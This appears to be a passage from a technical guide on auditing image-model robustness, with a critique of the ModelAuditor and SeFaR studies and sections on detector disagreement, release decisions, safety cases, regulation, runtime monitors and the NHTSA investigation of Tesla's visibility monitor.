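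For each change, Kuhn and Buettner trained four network designs three times each, with no augmentation, with AutoAugment and with ModelAuditor's suggestions. They state that the suggestions recovered 15–25% of the performance lost under shift. The histopathology results don't match that figure. The table shows balanced accuracy, and its last two columns show what share of the loss at the new hospital each kind of augmentation removed.

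| Network | Familiar hospital, no augmentation | New hospital, no augmentation | New hospital, ModelAuditor | Recovered by AutoAugment | Recovered by ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 95.3% | 40% | 70% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 94.9% | 47% | 61% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 28% | 29% |
| ViT | 98.3% | 73.8% | 88.4% | 52% | 60% |

On this reading, the suggestions recovered between 29% and 70% of the loss. The headline range may mix different quantities, such as the ViT's gain of 14.7 points and the cuts of up to 24% in the Brier score on the skin images. Wherever the headline range comes from, an auditor shouldn't use it to predict how much a retrained model will improve.

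AutoAugment is a fairer baseline than training without augmentation, and it recovered much of the loss without any audit. On chest X-rays from the new hospitals, ModelAuditor's lead over AutoAugment was 0.1 to 0.7 points of AUC, which was smaller than the combined standard error for every network. The evidence for ModelAuditor is strongest on the skin images. Its suggestions raised AUC for all four networks, though by only 0.2 points for the ViT, while AutoAugment lowered AUC for three of them. Training with operations drawn at random from the same list would show whether the language model's choices matter.

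Kuhn and Buettner also audited the retrained ViT with a fresh copy of ModelAuditor, and the ViT performed well under the simulated changes. But a model retrained on changes that an audit suggested will tend to do well when the same tool tests it again, for the reason given earlier for holding out whole families of corruption, so the independent evidence comes from the new hospital's images.

### Checking the melanoma report

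The clearest warning about automated reports comes from Kuhn and Buettner's own demonstration of ModelAuditor. They had it audit a well-known melanoma classifier for use in rural clinics with smartphone cameras. When ModelAuditor changed the image brightness modestly, the classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47. According to the written report, the model would miss every third melanoma under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half.

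A sensitivity of 0.47 means that the model misses 53% of melanomas in altered light. The report understates the danger by putting the figure at one in three, which is too low even for unaltered images, where the model misses 41%. It also attributes the problem to the wrong cause. Of every 53 melanomas missed in altered light, about 41 would also be missed in the original light, so better lamps would not prevent most of the misses.

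The report also called the model's confidence scores dangerously misleading, based on an expected calibration error of 0.11. That measure ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so it can't show on its own that the model is overconfident. An auditor would need to compare average confidence with accuracy. Sample size also matters. If a test set held 300 melanomas, the default 10% sample would contain 30, and a fall from 0.59 to 0.47 would represent about four patients.

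Kuhn and Buettner tested the classifier on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin images from other sources, and AUC fell by more than 15%. They take this as confirmation of the weaknesses ModelAuditor had listed (lighting, zoom and differences in equipment). But the classifier was trained on dermoscopic images, which a clinician takes through a lit magnifying instrument held to the skin. The Fitzpatrick17k images show off-centre lesions along with ears, hair and clothing, so many must be ordinary photographs. The test therefore changed both the hospital and the type of image, and probably the patients and the mix of diseases.

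That makes it a reasonable warning about smartphone use, where the type of image would change in the same way, but it can't show whether brightness or zoom caused the fall. To find out, an auditor could photograph the same lesions with a dermoscope and a phone, then vary the lighting and distance separately for each one.

ModelAuditor returns its scores as a table, so an auditor can recompute every number in the text from it. The auditor should also save the list of chosen operations and strengths and reuse it for the matched model. If the language model chose them separately for each model, the tests might differ.

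### SeFaR

The image operations in ModelAuditor alter a whole picture, and none of them can turn a sedan into a truck. SeFaR makes changes of that kind. It starts from a requirement with a condition and a consequence, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car will not accelerate". With $\phi_x$ for the condition, $\phi_y$ for the consequence, $N$ for the model and $\Delta(x,f)$ for image $x$ after an edit to feature $f$, the test takes images that meet the requirement and checks that

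$$\phi_x(\Delta(x,f)) \Rightarrow \phi_y\big(N(\Delta(x,f))\big).$$

The feature must be irrelevant to the requirement, as the colour of the vehicle ahead is here. Experts arrange the features in trees, with broad ones such as "background" at the top and narrow ones such as "blue" at the bottom. An image-editing model changes one broad feature. A second model, which handles both images and text, then describes how each failing image differs from its original. SeFaR groups similar descriptions and tests the most common differences separately in the next round, including any that the experts hadn't listed.

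That next round is important because a feature the editor produces often can be common among failures without causing them. In one group of failures, "blue" described 69% of the image pairs. But when SeFaR changed the vehicle to blue in fresh tests, the model failed in only 11.3% of them, compared with 39.7% for green. Slice discovery has the same weakness, so its findings need the same kind of follow-up test.

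Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving model on images in the style of the CARLA simulator, an object detector for a small rover at NASA, and a model that finds large rocks in photographs of Mars. They ran 1,000 tests for each feature by editing each of 100 images ten times. On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the condition, and 16.3% of the tests exposed a failure. A truck ahead caused failures in 10.5% of tests and a green truck in 25.5%, which was lower than the rate for green vehicles in general. For one requirement, changing both the lighting and a traffic-light pole made the driving model steer wrongly in 51.3% of tests, compared with 29.1% and 26.7% for each change alone.

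The 16.3% probably overstates the typical failure rate. Mozumder and colleagues left out most combinations of requirement and feature tree that had produced no failures at the broadest level. Some of the counted failures may also be invalid tests. If the model failed on every edited image that no longer met the condition, those images would account for about two fifths of the counted failures. The researchers inspected the worst case by eye and concluded that their automatic check had rejected valid images, which would make the true share smaller.

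A harder problem is that the editor may leave its own traces in the image. The driving model failed in 90.3% of tests for one requirement when the editor replaced the background, although most narrower changes to the background did much less harm. The driving model had learned from simulator images, and a new background from an image generator may differ from those in texture and colour as well as content. An auditor can measure this effect by having the editor reproduce the image unchanged and counting the failures that follow. For a car's colour, a better check is to change the colour in the simulator itself.

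The study includes no medical images. Telling the editor to make a scan look as if it came from another machine could cause it to add or remove a lesion, making the label wrong. A radiologist would have to check the edited scans without seeing the model's output.

### Why models can agree and all be wrong

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used five detectors to find conditions in which perception becomes unreliable. As a car approached a stop sign, they recorded each detector's confidence $p_i$ that the sign was there, then calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these values. They required the mean to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, which was about 26 metres at 30 mph on a dry road.

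In 972 simulated scenarios and 1,056 harsher ones, fog and low sun did the most harm of the weather conditions. Partly hidden signs were also a problem in good weather. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign, mean confidence was still almost zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 14 metres.

A large spread is a useful sign of trouble. In one drive with a real car at 10 mph, a person partly blocked the sign, and the mean fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at a distance of about 10 metres before recovering. The spread widened sharply as the mean fell.

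At 25 mph, the same kind of obstruction produced no such warning. When the car was 19 metres from the sign, its stopping distance, all five detectors gave the sign a confidence of about zero, with very little spread. Their mean confidence passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres, too late for a comfortable stop. Measuring only disagreement would have made the 19-metre point look like one of the safest moments of the drive.

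The arithmetic explains why. Let $y$ be 1 if the sign is there and 0 if it isn't. The average squared error of $n$ detectors splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y)^2 = (\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2.$$

Disagreement measures only $\sigma^2$. When all five detectors give zero for a real sign, $\sigma$ is zero even though the error is as large as it can be. Suppose each detector that finds the sign gives it 0.9 and the others give zero. Then $\sigma$ is 0.36 when one or four detectors find it, 0.44 when two or three do, and zero when none or all do. As fog thickens, disagreement can therefore rise and then fall while detection keeps getting worse.

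The procedure sets every confidence below 0.20 to zero, which makes false agreement slightly more likely. For example, five detectors with confidences between 0.02 and 0.19 then appear to agree perfectly.

The five detectors share many errors because they were all trained on the same photographs, from the public COCO collection, and because a person standing in front of a sign hides the same part of it from all of them. As with misses in successive frames, a shared cause makes joint misses far more common. If each detector misses 20% of signs, and 2% of signs are hidden well enough that all five miss them, joint misses are more than 60 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Five training runs of one adversarially augmented model would probably share even more errors, since they would also share the augmentations.

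An auditor can still use disagreement between models to choose which unlabelled frames people should check first, as long as people also check a random sample of frames on which the models agree. The auditor can also use later frames to find misses in earlier ones. Once the detectors have found the sign at 13 metres, the auditor knows it was there at 19 metres and can mark the earlier frames as misses without further labelling.

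### Software for the separate steps

Most of an audit needs no special agent or causal graph, and general-purpose libraries cover the routine steps.

- **Attacks:** The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox each run many attacks through one interface, which helps when an auditor has to write an adaptive attack. AutoAttack supplies the standard suite.
- **Formal verification:** auto_LiRPA calculates bounds on a network's outputs for a stated range of inputs.
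- **Corruptions:** TorchVision provides the basic image operations, including those in ModelAuditor, and MedMNIST-C adds medical ones.
- **Metrics:** The Metrics Reloaded package calculates measures for medical imaging, and MONAI, a library for medical image models, includes common segmentation scores.
- **Failure analysis:** FiftyOne lets an auditor filter and view images by the errors a model made on them. Captum produces saliency maps.
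- **Causal estimates:** DoWhy takes a graph, finds the adjustment variables, estimates the effect and runs checks such as replacing the factor with random values, which should reduce the effect to about zero.
- **Closed-loop driving:** CARLA simulates the car and its surroundings, and Scenic is a language for describing the scenes to simulate.

Public software changes over time, so an auditor should check the date of the last release and any unresolved bug reports before choosing a library. Reproducing one published result with the installed version is also worthwhile. The audit record should list every version number, because a different default setting, such as the number of attack steps, can change a score even when the model is the same.

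### Testing a tool with planted faults

Before relying on an audit tool, the auditor can test it on models with known faults and count how many it finds. The simplest way to plant a fault is to wrap a sound model in a small program that changes some of its correct answers to wrong ones whenever a chosen condition holds. The auditor then knows exactly how large the fault is and where it occurs.

1. Choose faults of the kind the tool is meant to find, in several sizes, such as losses of 2, 5, 10 and 20 points. Include a few that it has no means of finding, to see whether its report gives false reassurance.
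2. Prepare versions without a planted fault, to measure false alarms.
3. Write down what counts as a success. For instance, the tool must name the right condition and estimate the loss to within 3 points.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which versions are faulty run the tool and record every weakness it reports.
5. Repeat the test with new random seeds, and count successes and false alarms separately for each size of fault.

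The fault-free versions need care because even a sound model has real weaknesses, which a tool may correctly flag. For tools that analyse a table of results, the auditor can shuffle the column that records whether each answer was correct. This keeps overall accuracy the same but removes any connection between errors and conditions, so everything the tool flags is a false alarm. For tools that make their own images, the auditor can use operations that leave the images unchanged, such as a brightness factor of 1.

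A planted fault can have real side effects. Suppose the program turns 10% of correct answers into wrong ones at high ISO, in a model that would otherwise be 80% accurate. The causal audit should show the effect of high ISO growing by 8 points. It should also show a larger effect of darkness, because the camera raises ISO at night. If 90% of night images and 10% of day images have high ISO, as in the earlier example, darkness should lower accuracy by about 6 points more than it did without the fault. The auditor should work out these side effects in advance and not count them as false alarms.

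To test ModelAuditor, the auditor could lower a cancer-detection model's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 on darkened images. The tool's report should identify brightness as the cause, give the sensitivity of 0.60, and state that the model misses 40% of cancers in these images. The auditor should check the report's wording as well as its scores, since the error in the melanoma report was in its wording. One success isn't enough, because ModelAuditor's language model can choose different operations on each run. To test a disagreement measure, the auditor can cover road signs until every detector misses them and check whether the tool raises an alarm.

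A few trials give only imprecise estimates of a tool's detection and false-alarm rates. If a tool finds all 20 planted faults of a given size, its true detection rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. If it raises no false alarm in 30 fault-free trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the same confidence level.

False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose an audit examines 50 conditions, five of which weaken the model. If the tool detects 80% of real weaknesses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless conditions, it will flag on average four real weaknesses and 4.5 harmless conditions, so fewer than half of its findings will be right. Each finding therefore needs confirmation on new cases before a developer retrains the model because of it.

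Planted faults are usually cleaner than natural ones, so these detection rates probably overstate how well a tool finds natural faults. The rates also apply only to the version tested. A user can change ModelAuditor's language model by editing one line of code, and the new combination must go through the same trials.

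## Deciding on release and monitoring the model in use

An audit leads to one of four decisions: release the model, release it for narrower operating conditions, retrain it, or reject it. The pass marks set before testing settle most cases, but the auditor still has to distinguish a model that failed from one whose test was too small to give a clear result.

### From results to a decision

A hypothetical augmented detector must miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians in each of four conditions. The last column gives the highest miss rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

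| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,200 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Clear night | 1,200 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Fog by day | 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Rain at night | 600 | 24 | 5.6% |

The detector passes in clear weather. If the developer may release it for whichever conditions pass, correcting for the four tests raises the first two limits to 0.7% and 0.9%, which are still low enough. The detector clearly fails in rain at night, where even the lowest plausible miss rate is almost 3%. The fog result is inconclusive because one miss in 300 is consistent with either a good or a bad detector, so the developer needs more fog recordings before deciding whether to retrain.

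Releasing the detector for use only in clear weather makes sense only if something enforces the restriction. The sensor that runs a car's wipers can detect rain, but patchy fog and low sun are harder to recognise. In a hospital, software can read the scanner's model from the image file and reject scans from an untested machine, but it can't exclude patients with an illness that the file doesn't mention.

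Passing the audit is also no reason to prefer the augmented model to its matched ordinary model. On the tissue slides in the study by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training gave a net benefit only if more than about 37% of slides were corrupted. A clinic with few corrupted slides should use the ordinary model, provided that it passes its own audit.

Retraining is worth trying when the failures share a confirmed cause that new data or a different training method could remove. If low sun saturates the camera and the image contains no trace of a pedestrian, no training method can teach the model to detect her from that image. The developer then has to change the sensor or exclude low sun from the system's permitted operating conditions.

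### Writing the decision as a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. For the detector above, the claim might be that in clear weather, on roads with a 50 km/h speed limit, it finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. The developer can split this into smaller claims.

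| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians in time by day and night | Miss rates and longest gaps on new drives, for each slice | Test drives on streets used in training |
| Augmentation has not made any known group less safe | Case-by-case comparison with the matched model | A comparison based on one training run |
| The detector withstands stated attacks | Standard and adaptive attacks on every class, and printed patches | A stronger attack |
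| The car slows or hands over before rain or fog makes detection unreliable | Closed-loop tests of the monitor, alert and brakes | A monitor tuned on an earlier model |

The evidence column omits adversarial augmentation because augmentation gives a reason to expect robustness, but only the tests show whether the model is robust.

The weakest part of such a case is usually the step from the smaller claims to the main one. That step assumes the four claims cover every important way the detector could cause a collision. A cracked windscreen or a child in a costume may fit none of them. Testing can support each row of the table, but the completeness of the list depends on how hard people have looked for missing claims.

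An X-ray classifier needs a different argument, because a doctor stands between its output and the patient. Suppose a hospital wants to use one to move adults with a collapsed lung up the reading queue. The claim is that these patients get a diagnosis sooner and that nobody else waits dangerously long. The developer could support it with four pieces of evidence:

1. Sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, measured on new patients from that hospital and its scanners.
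2. Results for patients without a chest drain, together with the covering and pasting tests described earlier, to show that the classifier doesn't depend on the drain.
3. A replay of several weeks of X-rays in the order that the classifier would have ranked them, with the waiting time of every patient.
4. A check that the software rejects children's X-rays and images from machines outside the test.

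The argument for release is that radiologists still read every X-ray, so a miss by the classifier delays the diagnosis but doesn't prevent it. This argument fails if radiologists read unflagged images less carefully, so it also needs support from a reader study. If the developer trained the classifier on contrast changes, a good score on simulated contrast changes adds little support.

Developers can build a persuasive case by choosing favourable evidence. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute each claim, and the case should include any unresolved objections.

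### Why retraining on failures uses up the test set

When a model fails a test, the developer wants to see the failures, fix them and retest the model. Once the developer has used those failures to make fixes, the old test set no longer measures how the model handles unseen cases.

Suppose the X-ray classifier misses 12 of 400 collapsed lungs, all 12 in patients without a chest drain. The developer studies those images and adds similar ones to the training data, and the new version misses only two of the 400. Some of the gain is probably real, but the result probably overstates it, because the developer chose the new images to resemble the 12 misses. Another 400 collapsed lungs would include some that are hard to see for other reasons. Retesting only the 12 failures would be even less reliable, because a change of random seed could fix several of them while causing new misses elsewhere in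 the set.

Repeated attempts cause trouble even when nobody looks at the images. A model exactly at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-miss test with 299 cases. If a developer submits ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

Versions of one model share many errors, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 5%.

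The simplest remedy is to keep two collections. The developer may study every failure in the first. The auditor seals the second, uses it once for the release decision, and replaces it if the model fails.

New data are expensive, so an auditor may want to reuse a sealed set. The auditor can do this if the developer learns only whether each version passed. Until a version passes, the developer hears only "fail" and can't tailor the retraining to the cases in the set. The auditor can then divide the permitted 5% error among the planned attempts. With five attempts, each is allowed 1%, and the zero-miss test needs 459 cases instead of 299. The calculation no longer holds once the auditor reveals which cases the model missed, or even how many.

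An attack or corruption is no longer a fair test once the developer has trained the model on it. If a developer retrains against the auditor's adversarial patch, the next audit needs a different patch.

### What standards and law require

Some of the main documents are voluntary and some are law.

| Document | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Vehicle hazards that arise without any component breaking | No, unless a contract or regulator adopts it |
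| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles, from requirements and data to monitoring in use | No, with the same exception |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | No, with the same exception |
| FDA guidance on planned changes (final, first issued December 2024) | Updates to AI in medical devices that the agency has reviewed in advance | No, but the law behind it is |
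| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices (draft, January 2025) | Evidence for a marketing application and management after release | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Yes, from the dates given below |

ISO 21448 suits perception errors because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as the sun blinding a working camera. Under the standard, developers identify conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from known ones, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring after release. Cybersecurity threats are left to other standards, so a developer could test a model in fog under ISO 21448 and never consider an adversarial patch, unless another part of the safety work covers it.

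ISO/PAS 8800 adds tasks specific to machine learning, such as managing datasets and arguing that the trained model meets its safety requirements. UL 4600 lists what a safety case must address but leaves the developer to choose and justify the pass criteria. UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it does not directly apply to driver-assistance systems.

In the United States, Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a medical device manufacturer make changes set out in a plan authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. A plan might cover retraining an X-ray classifier on images from a new scanner, with the test data and pass marks fixed in advance. If the plan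 did not also describe a switch to adversarial training, that change would need a separate regulatory assessment.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends reporting performance for relevant patient groups and planning how to monitor the device. It also lists model evasion, the use of inputs crafted to cause a wrong output, as a security threat to AI.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It explicitly requires developers to take measures against "adversarial examples" where appropriate, but it sets no perturbation budget or minimum adversarial accuracy.

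The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products, where the original Act placed medical devices that need outside assessment. The Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in future rules there, so Article 15 does not directly bind the maker of a pedestrian detector.

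Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that China's mandatory vehicle standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers systems that do the driving themselves, at least under set conditions. The standard requires a safety-assurance process, sets performance requirements for responding to hazards, and calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations.

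None of the documents in the table requires adversarial augmentation. A developer may use it to meet Article 15, for example, but still has to show that the finished system is robust.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Release tests cover only anticipated conditions. A runtime monitor checks the model in use and signals when its output may be unreliable. One common kind, an out-of-distribution detector, gives each input a familiarity score $S(x)$ and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The simplest score is the model's highest class probability. Others measure how far the image lies from the training images in the network's feature space, or compare patterns of activity across its layers.

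Rare events make the alarm threshold hard to choose. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. Of 100,000 frames, it flags 95 unfamiliar and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. At 20 frames per second, it would raise about one false alarm every second. Requiring ten flagged frames in a row would remove many of these but delay each real warning by half a second.

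The threshold also depends on how the developer trained the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers. All the classifiers were ResNet-50 models trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but their training methods differed. These methods included PGD adversarial training, many kinds of augmentation, and newer recipes designed to raise accuracy. Eight test sets supplied unfamiliar images, ranging from objects similar to the ImageNet categories to handwritten digits and artificial patterns that imitate faults such as a failed sensor.

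Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at recognising unfamiliar images only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, 76.2%, although many people had assumed that the relationship held more generally. They measured detection by AUC, here the chance that a detector scores a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.38 below 76.2% accuracy and −0.08 above it, where detection declined slightly on average as accuracy rose.

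Most of the classifiers below 76.2% accuracy were adversarially trained. Adversarial training narrows the gaps between the scores for different classes, so confidence gives a monitor less information. As accuracy fell within this range, monitors based on the highest probability lost much more performance than monitors based on distance in feature space.

Other training methods weakened other monitors. Above the baseline accuracy, the detection performance of ReAct and SCALE, which adjust the network's internal activity, declined markedly. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to strong regularisation, including blending training images with MixUp and CutMix, which compresses the feature space and makes familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. They conclude that no detector is best for every training method.

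Developers can't use these averages to choose a monitor for a car or scanner. The study covers one architecture and everyday photographs, and it defines unfamiliar images as those whose correct label is outside the training categories. A pedestrian in fog still belongs to the pedestrian category, so a monitor could do well in this study but fail to flag foggy images. The controlled design does give good evidence that a monitor chosen for the ordinary model may not suit the augmented one.

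A confidence monitor can raise more false alarms and miss more unfamiliar scans when a developer moves it from the ordinary model to the augmented one. Suppose a confidence threshold of 0.60 flags 5% of familiar scans with the ordinary model and 25% with the augmented one, which is less confident. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 might bring false alarms back to 5%, but the monitor might then catch only half of the unfamiliar scans, down from 70% with the ordinary model. Resetting the threshold fixes the false alarms, but catching as many unfamiliar scans as before without raising false alarms again needs a different monitor, because the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scans now overlap more.

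An auditor should therefore retest the monitor on the augmented model, using shifted images as well as unfamiliar objects, and count how many of the model's harmful errors it catches. The auditor should also repeat the attack tests, since an attacker may look for a change that fools the model without setting off the monitor.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A second kind of monitor estimates accuracy over a batch of cases, such as a month of scans whose diagnoses nobody has confirmed yet. One method, average thresholded confidence, starts from labelled validation data. It chooses a confidence threshold $t$ so that the share of validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy $A_{\text{val}}$ there, then counts the share of new cases above the same threshold. With $c_i$ and $c_j$ for the confidences in the two sets,

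$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(c_i>t)=A_{\text{val}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(c_j>t).$$

If the model is 90% accurate on the validation scans and 90% of them have a confidence above 0.7, then $t$ is 0.7. If only 80% of the scans at a new hospital exceed 0.7, the method estimates an accuracy of 80%. The estimate is right only if confidence falls along with accuracy. A model that relies on a misleading hospital marker can be wrong with high confidence, which keeps the estimate high.

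*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most methods worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had mostly used synthetic corruptions, which made the methods look more dependable than they are. The benchmark includes tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital and a patient subgroup in a chest X-ray collection, so it is closer to medical use than the study by Krumpl and colleagues.

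A method can do well in this benchmark without giving a usable accuracy figure. Many of the methods produce only a score, and Yu and colleagues judge such scores by whether they put models or datasets in the right order. A score can rank five hospitals correctly without showing whether the model's accuracy at the worst one is 85% or 60%.

Augmentation could distort the estimates from some of the ten methods. Neighbourhood invariance, for example, alters each image several times and checks how often the predicted label stays the same. AugMix and RTDA train a model to give consistent answers to altered copies, whether or not those answers are right on a new scanner. Neighbourhood invariance could therefore overestimate the augmented model's accuracy relative to the matched model's. The auditor can check this by comparing estimated and true accuracy for both models on labelled data from several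 hospitals.

A small random sample with confirmed labels is often more useful. With 200 scans and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Sensitivity is harder to track because, at 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a sample of 200 contains about one cancer. To estimate it, the clinic has to collect confirmed cancers over time.

A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year sees about 30 cancers each quarter. If its model normally misses 10% of them, the clinic could investigate whenever a quarter has seven or more misses, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, the clinic would have only a 39% chance of detecting the change in a given quarter. If it instead waited for a year's 120 cancers and investigated at 19 or more misses, that chance would rise to about 90%, with a similar false-alarm rate. Some of those cancers are found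 only at the next screening, so the warning may arrive two or more years after the model got worse. Because of this delay, quick monitors of image noise, contrast and model confidence are worth having, even though none of them measures accuracy.

### Handing over control

An alarm helps only if a person or system can act on it in time. When an alarm goes off in a clinic, the software can withhold its output and send the scan to a radiologist. If this happens for 5% of 400 scans a day, radiologists must read 20 scans a day without the model, and the hospital needs enough staff to do so.

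A car has only seconds to respond to a hazard. Suppose it is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) towards a dust cloud with a stopped vehicle inside. The monitor takes 1 second to recognise the dust, and the driver takes another 4 to look up and brake. The car covers 125 metres in that time and another 52 while braking at 6 m/s², for a total of 177 metres. If the car starts slowing at 2 m/s² as soon as the monitor raises the alarm, the total falls to about 133 metres. If the monitor raises the alarm only after the camera has lost the vehicle ahead, the car may have less than either distance left in which to stop.

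The human driver can also fail to respond. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the camera that monitors the driver's attention does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Drivers often wear sunglasses in low sun, when glare is also most likely to impair the road-facing cameras.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

The NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) described earlier concerns a monitor of this kind. On 18 March 2026, the US road-safety regulator upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage.

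NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 3,203,754, up from 2,410,002 in the preliminary evaluation. The newer figure includes model years 2025 and 2026, so the increase does not mean the defect has spread. All nine incidents were crashes. Information about two came from the manufacturer, and information about the other seven came from mandatory crash reports or the media.

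Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and added software to detect when visibility was poor. It started work on an update to that software on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash that had happened the previous November. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

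In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much of what an auditor would want to know about any monitor. The request covers:

- the time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it, then to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement;
- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the monitor's training, validation and test data;
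- its true and false alarms, correct silences and missed cases, with the threshold used;
- any change made to reduce false braking, and whether it caused more real hazards to go undetected;
- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter also asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds after developing a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting. Tesla has said publicly that the method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Changing how the system processes images can make an old threshold unsuitable, just as changing the training method can.

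NHTSA has also asked about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The agency also wants monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would help turn crash counts into rates.

NHTSA suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements, including a claim that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions", and asks Tesla whether they match what FSD can do. In an earlier letter, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, questioned a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

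Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and US law allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer fully. The investigation still appears to be open, since a timeline that Digital Trends published after a crash on 13 October lists the March upgrade but no recall or closure in this case.

The case concerns how well a system detects impaired cameras and warns the driver. NHTSA does not discuss adversarial augmentation in its account, so the crashes are not evidence for or against it, but they are a reason for auditors to test the monitor, the alert and the driver's response together.

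### When to audit again

A release decision applies to one set of weights used with particular equipment in particular conditions. The developer should list in advance the events that would require the decision to be reconsidered.

| Event | What may have changed | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New camera, lens or mounting position | Noise, viewing angle, effect of patches | Recorded weather, printed patches, monitor thresholds |
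| New scanner or scanner software | Contrast, sharpness, noise | Paired or phantom images, sensitivity at the fixed threshold |
| New hospital or city | Patients, labelling, roads, local habits | New local cases for each slice |
| New training data, recipe or fine-tuning | Potentially every answer | The whole audit, on a fresh sealed set |
| Compression or a new chip | Rounding, speed | Attacks and clean cases on the final device |
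| New decision threshold, monitor or alert | Misses, false alarms, human response | Closed-loop drives or a reader study |
| Stronger published attack | Knowledge of the model's weaknesses | The new attack, adapted to the model |
| Serious incident or unexplained rise in alarms | Unknown | Recent cases, compared with those in the audit |

Updates to scanner software are easy to miss, because the hospital may install one without telling the supplier of the model. The supplier can have its program read the software version from each image file and stop, or alert someone, when the version is new. Gradual changes have no single event to prompt an audit, so the developer should also set a latest date for the next one. For example, the average age of a hospital's patients may rise over five years without any single month looking unusual.

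A repaired system also needs to be tested again. Digital Trends reports that in December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million US vehicles for a software update to strengthen the safeguards against misuse of Autopilot, a separate driver-assistance product. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after finding crashes in cars that already had it.
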